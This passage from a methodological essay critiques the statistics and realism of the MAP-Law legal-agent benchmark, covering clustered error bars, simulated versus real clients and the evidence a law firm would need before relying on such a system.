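| Wrongful dismissal | 5 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Year-end bonus | 3 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Non-compete clause | 3 | 0.000 | 7.00 | 3.00 |

The DeepSeek controller seems almost as uniform. Its average number of rounds is a whole number for six of the seven types, which suggests that it took the same number of rounds in every case of those types, even if the client's story differed from case to case.

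For the rule-based controller, the number of texts follows the same pattern as the number of rounds. A case that it covers takes nine texts, and a case that it fails takes 21. If $f$ is the share of failed cases, then

$$\text{average rounds} = 4 + 3f, \qquad \text{average texts} = 9 + 12f.$$

With 11 failures in 50 cases, $f$ is 0.22 and the formulas give 4.66 rounds and 11.64 texts, exactly the published averages. They also fit all four of the new thirty-case sets:

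| Seed | Failed cases | $f$ | Rounds, formula and reported | Texts, formula and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 of 30 | 0.300 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10 of 30 | 0.333 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 21 | 8 of 30 | 0.267 | 4.8 | 12.2 |
| 84 | 14 of 30 | 0.467 | 5.4 | 14.6 |

Both the texts and the rounds match, which makes it more likely that only the mix of cases changed. Cheng and colleagues describe the rule-based controller as unstable across the new sets, but it may have behaved identically on every type of case each time. They do not report these results by type.

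When cases of one type succeed or fail together, a second case of that type adds little information. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. If $n$ is the total number of cases, $n_c$ is the number of type $c$, and cases of the same type always have the same result, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_c n_c^2} = \frac{2500}{428} \approx 5.8.$$

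The 50 cases then give about as much information as six independent cases. The figure is lower than the number of types, seven, because the types are unequal in size, and three of them supply 31 of the cases.

Full correlation is an extreme assumption, although it fits the rule-based controller's results. If $\rho$ is the correlation between cases of the same type, the effective sample size is $50/(1 + 7.56\rho)$, or about 28 when $\rho = 0.1$.

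Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made in much the same way, by filling in templates of school mathematics problems with different details. For the small model Qiu tested, the correlation between problems from one template was about 0.74. At that correlation, MAP-Law's fifty cases would have an effective sample size of between seven and eight.

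Qiu also repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems to see how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the ten-template design, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Clustering isn't always this severe. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks from 12 software projects. Real disputes of the same type might also differ more than generated ones do, so fifty real cases of seven types could well contain more information than MAP-Law's fifty.

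### Error bars that allow for clusters

A standard error measures how far a score would typically move if someone drew a new sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a version for questions that come in groups. In essence, it adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

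Here $s_i$ is the score on case $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average. Deviations within a group mostly cancel out if the scores vary independently, but they add up and increase the error if the scores rise and fall together. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

For MAP-Law's rule-based controller, the ordinary standard error is 0.059 and the clustered one is 0.157. With the clustered error, the 95% interval around its coverage of 0.780 widens from 0.66–0.90 to 0.47–1.09. Coverage cannot exceed 1, which suggests that seven groups are too few for this method. Even when Qiu used a more sophisticated method, resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, found that only a Bayesian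 model with the groups built in gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. The clustered error for MAP-Law is therefore a better estimate than the ordinary one, but still rough.

The same calculation applies to DeepSeek's lead. Because DeepSeek always scores 1.000, its lead is 1 in the eleven failed cases and 0 in the rest, and averages 0.22. That is only 1.4 clustered standard errors, although it is 3.7 ordinary ones, which looks conclusive. DeepSeek did better on two types and tied on five.

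Whether to cluster depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only these seven templates in these proportions, the templates are not a sample from a larger set, and DeepSeek's lead is almost certain. If it concerns other kinds of dispute, or other ways of writing a wage claim, the templates are the sample, and the sample size is seven. Qiu makes a related point with a mathematics test grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals were much too narrow when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, but wide enough when the mix stayed fixed.

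Running the same fifty cases twice shows how much chance affects the agent's decisions, but the sample size is still fifty.

### What a clean record rules out

The clustered formula is useless for DeepSeek's own score, because fifty identical results have a standard error of zero. It is more informative to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses this bound for safety tests that find no harmful answers. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is

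$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the original cases | 50 | 5.8% |
| Each case Qwen-Plus ran, including the new sets | 170 | 1.7% |
| Each type of dispute | 7 | 35% |

The 5.8% bound assumes that the fifty cases are independent draws from the cases the system will face. The 35% bound assumes that the seven types are independent draws from the relevant types of dispute, and that the system either passes every case of a type or fails every one. Both bounds also assume that the program scores correctly. The 35% bound uses seven rather than the effective sample size of 5.8 because, as Kaur points out, the exact formula needs a whole number of trials.

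The 35% is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the controller would fail. If the true failure rate were 35%, seven successes in a row would still happen one time in twenty. Cheng and colleagues chose common types rather than drawing the seven at random, so neither figure should be taken as exact. The table still shows why another thousand cases from the same templates would barely help. A researcher would need 59 types without a failure to bring the bound below 5%.

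### Ties at the top and a hard subset

When a test is too easy, every system gets the top score, so the scores can't distinguish between them. This is called a ceiling effect. The four language models in MAP-Law all scored 1.000 and differed only in token use and response time. DeepSeek used about 2,600 tokens per case and MiniMax-M2.7 about 4,100, while response times ranged from 18 seconds for Qwen-Plus to 60 seconds for MiniMax.

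The paper's conclusion that the control structure matters more than the model may be true, but the models all got full marks, and a benchmark this easy could hide large differences between them. To compare the models, the benchmark would need cases that at least some of them fail, such as consultations with contradictory facts or a provision missing from the first search.

The experiment on the eleven hard cases has the opposite problem. Cheng and colleagues selected those cases because the rule-based controller had failed them, so its score of zero was guaranteed. Suppose two equally good systems each independently fail a random 22% of cases. On the cases the first system failed, it scores zero and the second scores about 78%. Choosing the cases the second system failed would reverse the result.

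Cheng and colleagues say the subset is meant for diagnosis, not for testing average performance. It is useful for that, but it can't show how much better Qwen-Plus is than the rule-based controller in general. A fairer hard set would be chosen by someone who had not seen any system's results, or would pool the failures of several systems and leave those systems out of the comparison.

### Does the law support the claim?

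A stricter score could start with two lawyers deciding separately, without knowing which system found a text, whether the text and the client's facts support the element. They should also check that each cited provision exists, was in force on the relevant date and says what the answer claims. A program can do some of this cheaply by looking up article numbers in an official database. But it would miss the apparent mistake in MAP-Law's overtime example, because Article 44 of the Labor Contract Law exists but isn't about overtime.

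In *Position* (September 2026, not the 2025 paper of the same title), Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed a test designed to catch mistakes like this. They argue that researchers should judge legal answers by warrant. A claim has warrant if the cited authority exists, supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and circumstances, is current, and has the legal force that the system attributes to it.

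Their main example is a person who has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite a real and relevant rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but it would be wrong because the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would have annotators give every important claim one of seven labels. The examples here apply the labels to Chinese labour law:

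| Label | Cited source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | Article 43 of the Labor Contract Law | An employer must tell its union the reasons before dismissing someone |
| Inferential support | Article 47 | The clerk's normal severance is 40,000 yuan, given four years' service at 10,000 a month |
| Partial support | Article 40 | Thirty days' notice is enough to make a dismissal lawful |
| Contradiction | Article 42 | An employer can dismiss a pregnant employee for incompetence if it gives notice |
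| No address | Article 44 | Overtime pay is at least 150% of normal wages |
| Out of scope | Jiangsu's local rule on unions | A Beijing employer without a union must notify one |
| Unsettled | Conflicting court rulings | An employer without a union never has to notify one |

A matcher based on shared words could credit most of these, because the source and the claim tend to use the same vocabulary.

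Annotators also judge how the system handled any uncertainty. A good answer may need to state a narrower rule, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or correct a false assumption. Refusing to answer is a failure if the system could have said something useful. An answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit on this measure, whatever else it does well.

The proposal also gives more weight to claims that could do more harm. If $w(c)$ is the weight of claim $c$, the error is

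$$\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathbb{I}[c \text{ lacks proper support}]}{\sum_c w(c)},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the claim lacks proper support and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer makes four sound background claims with a weight of 1 each and gets a filing deadline wrong, with a weight of 5. Only a fifth of its claims are wrong, but the weighted error is 5/9, or 0.56. MAP-Law gives every element the same weight, so missing the one that decides the case costs no more than missing a formality.

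Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on 18 answers to six questions, which they wrote by hand so that some would pass simpler checks but still fail the user. All 18 passed the checks that their sources existed and were on topic, but only seven responded appropriately to the user. This shows that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be less useful if the labels rarely changed the verdict on real systems.

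The main objection is the time experts would need. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions. At that rate, one set of answers for fifty consultations would take 25 to 50 hours, which seems reasonable for a benchmark that makes claims about legal work.

### Judging every step

An agent can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another September 2026 proposal, tests for this with 3,414 questions on Chinese law. A language model judges the agent's whole record, including its searches and intermediate reasoning, against a checklist for each question, looking for 27 kinds of error. Some concern the law, such as leaving out an exception or matching the facts to the wrong element. Others concern the process, such as reaching a conclusion too early or misreading a search result.

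When agents answered closed questions correctly, an average of 68% of the records still contained at least one legal error, and 37% contained at least one process error. A benchmark that marked only final answers would have missed all of these errors. The choice of model also mattered within a single control structure, which could not be seen from MAP-Law's tie. In the LawThinker framework, GPT-5.4 made at least one process error in 46% of runs, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 93%.

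Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six models all failed it on each of four attempts. They did this to concentrate on difficult material, but it makes the error rates higher than a typical user would see on ordinary legal questions.

The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with legal experts 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 95.1% of the time. False alarms have a large effect on a measure that counts any record with at least one error, because the judge checks each record for 19 kinds of legal error. If it wrongly flagged each kind 5% of the time, independently, it would find an error in 62% of records with no legal errors. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, and Zhou and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate separately. The 68% is therefore good evidence that correct answers can come with bad reasoning, but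 weak evidence of how often they do. Lee and colleagues' correction would help if experts first labelled enough error-free records to measure the false-alarm rate.

MAP-Law's logs would suit this kind of review. Lawyers could start with the dismissal and social-insurance cases and look for the first step where each consultation went wrong.

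## Testing whether synthetic results carry over to practice

Lawyers could review MAP-Law's logs to judge whether the controller deserved its score of 1.000, but their judgment would apply only to invented clients and a simulated search. To learn how a system would perform in a law office, researchers have to compare its synthetic results with results from more realistic conditions.

Which results to compare between the benchmark and practice depends on the decision they will inform. A firm that wants to know how many answers its lawyers will have to correct needs the absolute score to carry over. A firm choosing between two products needs only the ranking to carry over, even if both scores fall. A developer deciding whether to keep a component, such as the map, needs the direction of its effect to carry over, meaning the system does better with the component than without it in both settings.

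Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics that helps to keep these apart. If $\psi_s(\pi)$ is the score of system $\pi$ in simulation and $\psi_r(\pi)$ is its score on the same measure in the real environment, the gap is

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi).$$

For two systems $A$ and $B$, it follows that

$$\psi_r(A) - \psi_r(B) = \big[\psi_s(A) - \psi_s(B)\big] - \big[G(A) - G(B)\big].$$

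System $A$ therefore keeps its lead unless its gap exceeds $B$'s by more than that lead. In MAP-Law, the DeepSeek controller leads the rule-based one by 0.22 on coverage. If real files lowered DeepSeek's coverage by 0.30 and the rule-based controller's by 0.20, the absolute scores would be badly wrong, but DeepSeek would still lead by 0.12. The same arithmetic applies to a component, where $A$ is the system with it and $B$ is the system without it.

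Model rankings sometimes reverse when test conditions change. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which language models had to call software tools. With requests in English, GPT-5 made errors 13.5% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B 5.5%. With requests in Chinese, the rates rose to 28.5% and 46.5%, respectively. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. Someone who had tested only in English would have picked the worse model for Chinese users.

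### Generated questions and human questions

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether generated questions rank systems in the same order as human-written ones. All the systems used retrieval-augmented generation and ran on a commercial platform from Pegasystems, a software company with which two of the three researchers are affiliated.

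The researchers used four datasets, none of them legal. SQuAD and ASQA contain questions about Wikipedia articles. Launchpad and Sales contain real questions that people asked Pegasystems' internal assistants about its products and sales material. For each dataset, the researchers used 94 to 100 human questions and had GPT-4o write 100 new questions and answers from a sample of the documents. They did not filter the generated questions and answers, because they wanted to know how a simple generator performs.

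To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of systems and asks whether both benchmarks put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. Four systems make six pairs, so a single disagreement gives $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

In one experiment, all the systems used the same language model and differed only in retrieval. The standard version retrieved up to five passages, while the others retrieved one, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched the question. The systems ranked similarly on the generated and human questions. Averaged over the datasets, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference answer. It was 0.67 both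 for another measure of shared wording and for a measure of similar meaning.

The other experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales results. The generated and human questions often ranked the models differently, and tau was near zero or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure. Models that did better on the generated questions sometimes did worse on the human ones.

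Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The generated questions were mostly simpler and more specific than those from real users, which could be vague, and this difference may matter more when the models write in different styles. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the reference answers, which may have favoured its own style when it was one of the models compared.

The systems also scored higher on generated questions throughout, so the absolute scores did not carry over. Retrieving more text tended to improve answers on both kinds of question, so the direction of that effect mostly did carry over. But on a measure of whether the search puts relevant passages first, average agreement was only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not enough for a human one, where the system that retrieved only one passage fell behind. A synthetic benchmark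 could therefore make retrieving a single passage look adequate.

The good agreement on retrieval settings is encouraging, but it may have been fairly easy to achieve. The settings differed mainly in how much text the model received, and more text usually helped, so a benchmark had to detect only that one effect. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would also reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. An average that high over four datasets is more convincing, though the researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few systems. The human benchmark is also imperfect, because experts made the reference answers for Launchpad and Sales by editing the assistant's original replies, which could favour systems that write like it.

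For legal benchmarks, the study gives some reason to trust a synthetic test for tuning the number of search results, and less reason to trust one for choosing a language model. It doesn't settle how to treat MAP-Law's main comparison, because replacing fixed rules with DeepSeek changes how the queries are written, which affects retrieval, and also introduces a language model.

### Simulated clients and real ones

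A consultation is a conversation, so a benchmark for it needs someone to play the client. Two studies using τ-bench replaced the simulated customers with people and kept the agent the same. In τ-bench, an agent handles shop orders or flight bookings by talking to a customer and changing records in a database. A program then checks whether the final records are correct.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the language model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A benchmark that reported only one of these figures would have partly measured the simulated customer.

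The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. Most of the gap between that figure and 67% comes from the choice of tasks. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The agent would therefore average 50% on these tasks with simulated customers, only about five points more than with the American participants.

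The average hides larger errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarize these errors as

$$\sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points.

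Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks using five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance can't as easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although that level, like the others, contains only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, though the first rate comes from only 22 people. The simulated customer also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points against 11.7. A benchmark with one kind of simulated client would not show this difference.

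*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 user simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated users, reaching 77.8%, which the researchers call an "easy mode".

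The conversations help to explain the difference. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote a short message in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for people, and was polite in 49.0%, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. The simulated customers also objected less when something went wrong. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters gave lower success rates than real customers did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the instructions rather than to realism.

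It may be hard to fix this by asking a simulator to behave more naturally. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a new prompt based on the researchers' findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human. But the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and it became a worse guide to the agent's success.

People also disagreed with the scoring program. Of the conversations it marked as failures, they judged 70.6% to be successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged a third to be failures or only partly successful. The customers could have been wrong, since someone may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, just as a legal client could be pleased with bad advice. But such a large disagreement would be a good reason to have lawyers read a sample of the consultations.

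A scripted client is likely to be even more cooperative than a simulated one. If the script contains the date of a dismissal, the agent gets that date as soon as it asks. A real client might give the date of the last payslip, answer a different question or stop replying. Scripted replies therefore make asking the client a quick and reliable way to get facts, which probably raises the score of every agent that asks questions. They may also change the ranking, since an agent that asks five precise questions could beat one that searches first on the benchmark, but lose to it with real clients who answer only two.

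The human participants also had advantages over real clients. They were playing a role from written instructions, so they had the facts in front of them and nothing at stake. An employee with a real grievance has to work out which facts matter, and may be wrong about some of them. I would not assume that the five-point or fourteen-point differences apply to law, where the difference could well be larger.

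Zhou and colleagues recommend an inexpensive check in which researchers use simulated users for a broad comparison of the agents, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with real people. The smaller set covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The researchers then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. For MAP-Law, running two consultations for each of the seven types of dispute would take only fourteen conversations per controller. That would be too few to estimate a success rate, but enough to notice if the agents depended on clients who always answer.

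### Tests closer to practice

Several recent evaluations of legal AI replace some synthetic parts with real ones, but each still leaves out something a law firm or a member of the public would need to know.

In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures published an evaluation of 23 AI models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, the evaluation used 252 scenarios that were developed with legal-aid experts and covered the law of six American states. The models could run real web searches and ask follow-up questions, but GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and a program marked each conversation against the experts' criteria.

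The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a particular local service, such as a legal-aid office. Most models often pointed to national directories, leaving users to work out which listed programme serves their area. The best model met 76.37% of the criteria overall, below the 80% that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. The simulated client may have inflated these scores, for the reasons above. The evaluation also stops at the end of the conversation, so it can't measure whether anyone found a lawyer or kept their home.

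The earlier *VLAIR* study of legal research, described in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, put 200 questions about US law to four AI products and to a control group of lawyers, which most benchmarks lack. A firm will judge an AI tool that answers 80% of such questions correctly differently depending on whether its lawyers answer 60% or 95% correctly. But the study doesn't test the work of getting the facts from a client, because written research questions come with the problem already defined.

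Vendors can test their systems on material that outsiders never see. Legora (2026), which sells AI software to law firms, runs its benchmark inside the product its customers use. The benchmark has 5,161 cases across 28 practice areas. For each case, a lawyer wrote a weighted checklist of what a good answer must contain. Legora reports that the language models it tested performed similarly on short tasks but differed more on work that would take a senior associate a week or more.

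Legora has a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders can't check most of them. It has released only one case and publishes scores only relative to the average, so a reader can't tell how often the product makes a serious mistake. It describes the material as real client cases, but also says that partner firms and its own staff drafted the benchmark's cases, so they may have lost some of the messiness of the originals. Only 75 of the 5,161 cases concern employment.

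The company also reports that its product improved by about 5% in two months with the same language models. It uses failures on the benchmark cases to decide what to fix and then measures the product on the same cases, so some of the improvement may apply only to them. Cases that the developers had never seen would be a better test.

Another November 2026 study, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, used real cases in which people had received bad help. Escher, Elliott and colleagues collected 65 American court decisions about the unauthorized practice of law, the offence of giving legal advice without a licence. For each decision, they wrote a description of the person's situation and three requests for help, and sent them to 23 chatbots. A language model classified 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as the kind of legal advice only lawyers may give.

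That percentage measures whether the chatbots gave advice, not whether the advice was good. Four lawyers each read ten conversations to assess quality. They complained more about questions the chatbots failed to ask than about invented citations. When users asked about a car accident, for example, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, although a lawyer knows that clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, chatbots suggested ways to do so without finding out whether the person could afford to keep the house.

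A benchmark with complete, sorted facts would hide these kinds of failure. But the researchers wrote all three requests in advance, so a chatbot that asked a question would not have received an answer. The conversations can show that a chatbot failed to ask, but not what it would have done with the answer. Forty conversations chosen for detailed reading also can't show how common each failure is. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably phrase their questions differently, but point out that collecting conversations from people in sensitive situations would put them at risk.

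A randomized trial can test whether a tool improves the work of the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign lawyers or law students to work with or without the tool, and graders mark the results without knowing who used it. Unlike a test of the software alone, this design captures how people respond to the tool's output, such as whether a lawyer corrects a bad draft or accepts it because it reads well. The trial still has to use suitable tasks. If students spend two hours writing memos about invented facts, the trial shows how the tool affects students writing such memos, but provides little evidence about its effect on experienced lawyers or clients.

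To measure how much a synthetic score overstates performance in practice, researchers need to run the same system on both generated and real cases and keep everything else constant. None of these designs can measure that on its own.

### Replacing one part at a time

If MAP-Law's coverage fell at a law firm, the cause could be the clients' stories, the database, or element lists that didn't fit the firm's disputes. An experiment that replaces these parts separately and in combination can tell the causes apart. Each part has two versions:

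- The cases are either generated or taken from closed files.
- The system's element lists are either the benchmark's own or ones that an independent lawyer wrote from the law.
- The search is either simulated or a real legal database.

This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. The numbers below are invented to show how to read four of them, all of which use the benchmark's own element lists.

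| | Simulated search | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| Generated cases | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Authentic cases | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Real search alone costs 0.15, and authentic cases alone cost 0.10. If the losses simply added up, the score with both would be $0.95 - 0.15 - 0.10 = 0.70$. The actual score is 0.55, so the two parts interact:

$$0.55 - 0.80 - 0.85 + 0.95 = -0.15.$$

This could easily happen in legal research. If a client writes "they just stopped my money", the agent has little to build a query from. A simulated retriever may still return the right provision because its collection contains so little else, and a real database may return it when a generated case produces a clear query. But when the query is vague and the database is large, the agent may never find the provision.

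Multiplying the losses wouldn't have predicted the result either. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests treating the validity of an AI agent's score as at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its scoring. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, for example, the product is 0.42, much lower than any of them. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and it is a helpful warning against checking only the weakest part. Applied to the losses in the table, the same method gives

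$$0.95 \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.72,$$

which is still far above 0.55. The only reliable way to learn the combined effect is to measure it.

The researcher would then repeat the four combinations with the independent lawyer's element lists. Throughout the experiment, lawyers should score the results against one fixed list of their own, without knowing which combination produced them.

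Authentic files cause some practical difficulties. Someone who has read the closed file has to play the client and answer questions, and should reveal only what the client knew at the time. The generated and authentic cases also need to cover the same types of dispute in the same proportions. Finally, someone has to prepare simulated search results for the authentic cases, preferably no more complete than those for the generated ones.

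Measuring an interaction takes more cases than measuring a single score, because the uncertainty of all four scores adds up. If each case either passes or fails and each combination has 100 independent cases, the standard error of the −0.15 interaction is about 0.08, making it barely distinguishable from chance. With 200 cases per combination, the standard error would be about 0.05. Running the same cases with both kinds of search would usually make the comparison more precise, but clustering of cases by type would make it less precise.

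A team that can't run all eight combinations could start with five: the fully synthetic one, the three that replace a single part with its real counterpart, and the fully real one. These would show whether the losses from replacing each part separately add up to the total loss, but not which parts interact. If the losses don't add up, the team can run the remaining three combinations.

The experiment should include at least two systems, since its most useful result may be their ranking. For example, a rival that scored 0.85 with everything synthetic and 0.65 with authentic cases and real search would score 0.10 lower than the first system on the synthetic benchmark and 0.10 higher on the realistic one. To test whether a component such as the map helps, the researcher would run one system with and without it in every combination of cases and search. If the map helps with generated cases but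 makes no difference with authentic ones, the synthetic result has not carried over, even if the scores are high.

### Before lawyers rely on it

Even a good score on authentic files doesn't show that a system is ready for use. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, found that the state's court rules and professional guidance repeatedly tell lawyers to understand and check their AI tools, but that hardly any of the evidence they would need to do this exists. Instead, institutions rely on training, written policies and human review.

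Human review is much better at catching invented citations than omissions. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist, but if the tool has missed a controlling case or a material fact, nothing in the answer shows the omission. Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the work. That may be slightly too strong, since an experienced employment lawyer might notice at a glance that an answer never mentions the union, though a lawyer outside that field probably wouldn't.

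If a system handles $N$ consultations, makes a serious error in a share $e$ of them, and lawyers catch a share $d$ of the errors, then the expected number that reach clients is

$$N \times e \times (1 - d).$$

If a tool makes errors in 5% of 1,000 consultations and lawyers catch 80% of them, ten bad answers reach clients. If half of the errors are omissions, and lawyers catch only 20% of those but still 80% of the rest, the number rises to 25. A firm that measures only the tool's error rate can't tell these situations apart.

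Before a supervised trial, in which a lawyer checks every answer before the client sees it, I think a firm should have at least the following evidence:

- The system's results on the firm's own closed files, with the real database, broken down by type of dispute and seriousness of error.
- Results from fault injection, including how often the system fails silently when the search misses a provision or returns repealed law.
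- A test of the reviewers, in which lawyers check answers containing planted errors, including omissions, and the firm records how many they catch and how long it takes.

A synthetic benchmark can help decide which systems are worth this effort, but neither it nor an informal pilot can replace any of it. Williams points out that pilots are usually not recorded or shared, and that they use whatever documents are at hand.

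During the trial, a lawyer should answer a random sample of the consultations before seeing the system's answers. This takes time, but it can reveal omissions that ordinary review would miss. The firm should also keep the system's original drafts, because the corrected versions only show how well the lawyer and the system do together.

### Before clients rely on it alone

When the system is used unsupervised, no lawyer corrects its answers, so all 50 bad answers in the example above would reach clients. The questions also come from members of the public instead of lawyers. Lou and Shin's distinction matters here because a system that does well with facts sorted by a lawyer may do much worse for someone without a lawyer. The evidence therefore has to come from members of the public using the system themselves, including older people and those who speak less standard forms of the language.

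A supervised trial can provide some of this evidence if clients talk to the system directly and a lawyer checks each answer before the client receives it. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the uncorrected answers contain a serious error, the firm would need 299 independent consultations in a row without a serious error. For fewer than 0.1%, it would need 2,995. It would need that many for each type of dispute for which it wants to make the claim, so it would be sensible to start with a narrow service in which mistakes are easy to reverse.

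The firm also has to follow clients after the conversation ends, because a missed filing deadline may go unnoticed for months, and a client who was wrongly told that a dismissal was lawful may never find out. Researchers would need to record what clients did with the advice and what happened to their claims.

A system used without supervision should often be compared with having no lawyer. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, cited by EconoTimes, found that low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Requiring a system to match a good lawyer could deny these people a tool that would leave them better off. But bad advice can be worse than none, for instance if it leads a migrant to file a form that draws the authorities' attention. Escher and colleagues argue that it is not enough to assert that chatbots are better than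 nothing. A trial could test that claim by giving some people the system and others the ordinary self-help material, then comparing outcomes.

Much of this evidence would also become outdated if the vendor replaced the language model or the legislature amended the statute, because the old error rates would apply to a service that clients no longer receive. The firm would have to repeat at least the tests on closed files before letting the new version advise anyone unsupervised.
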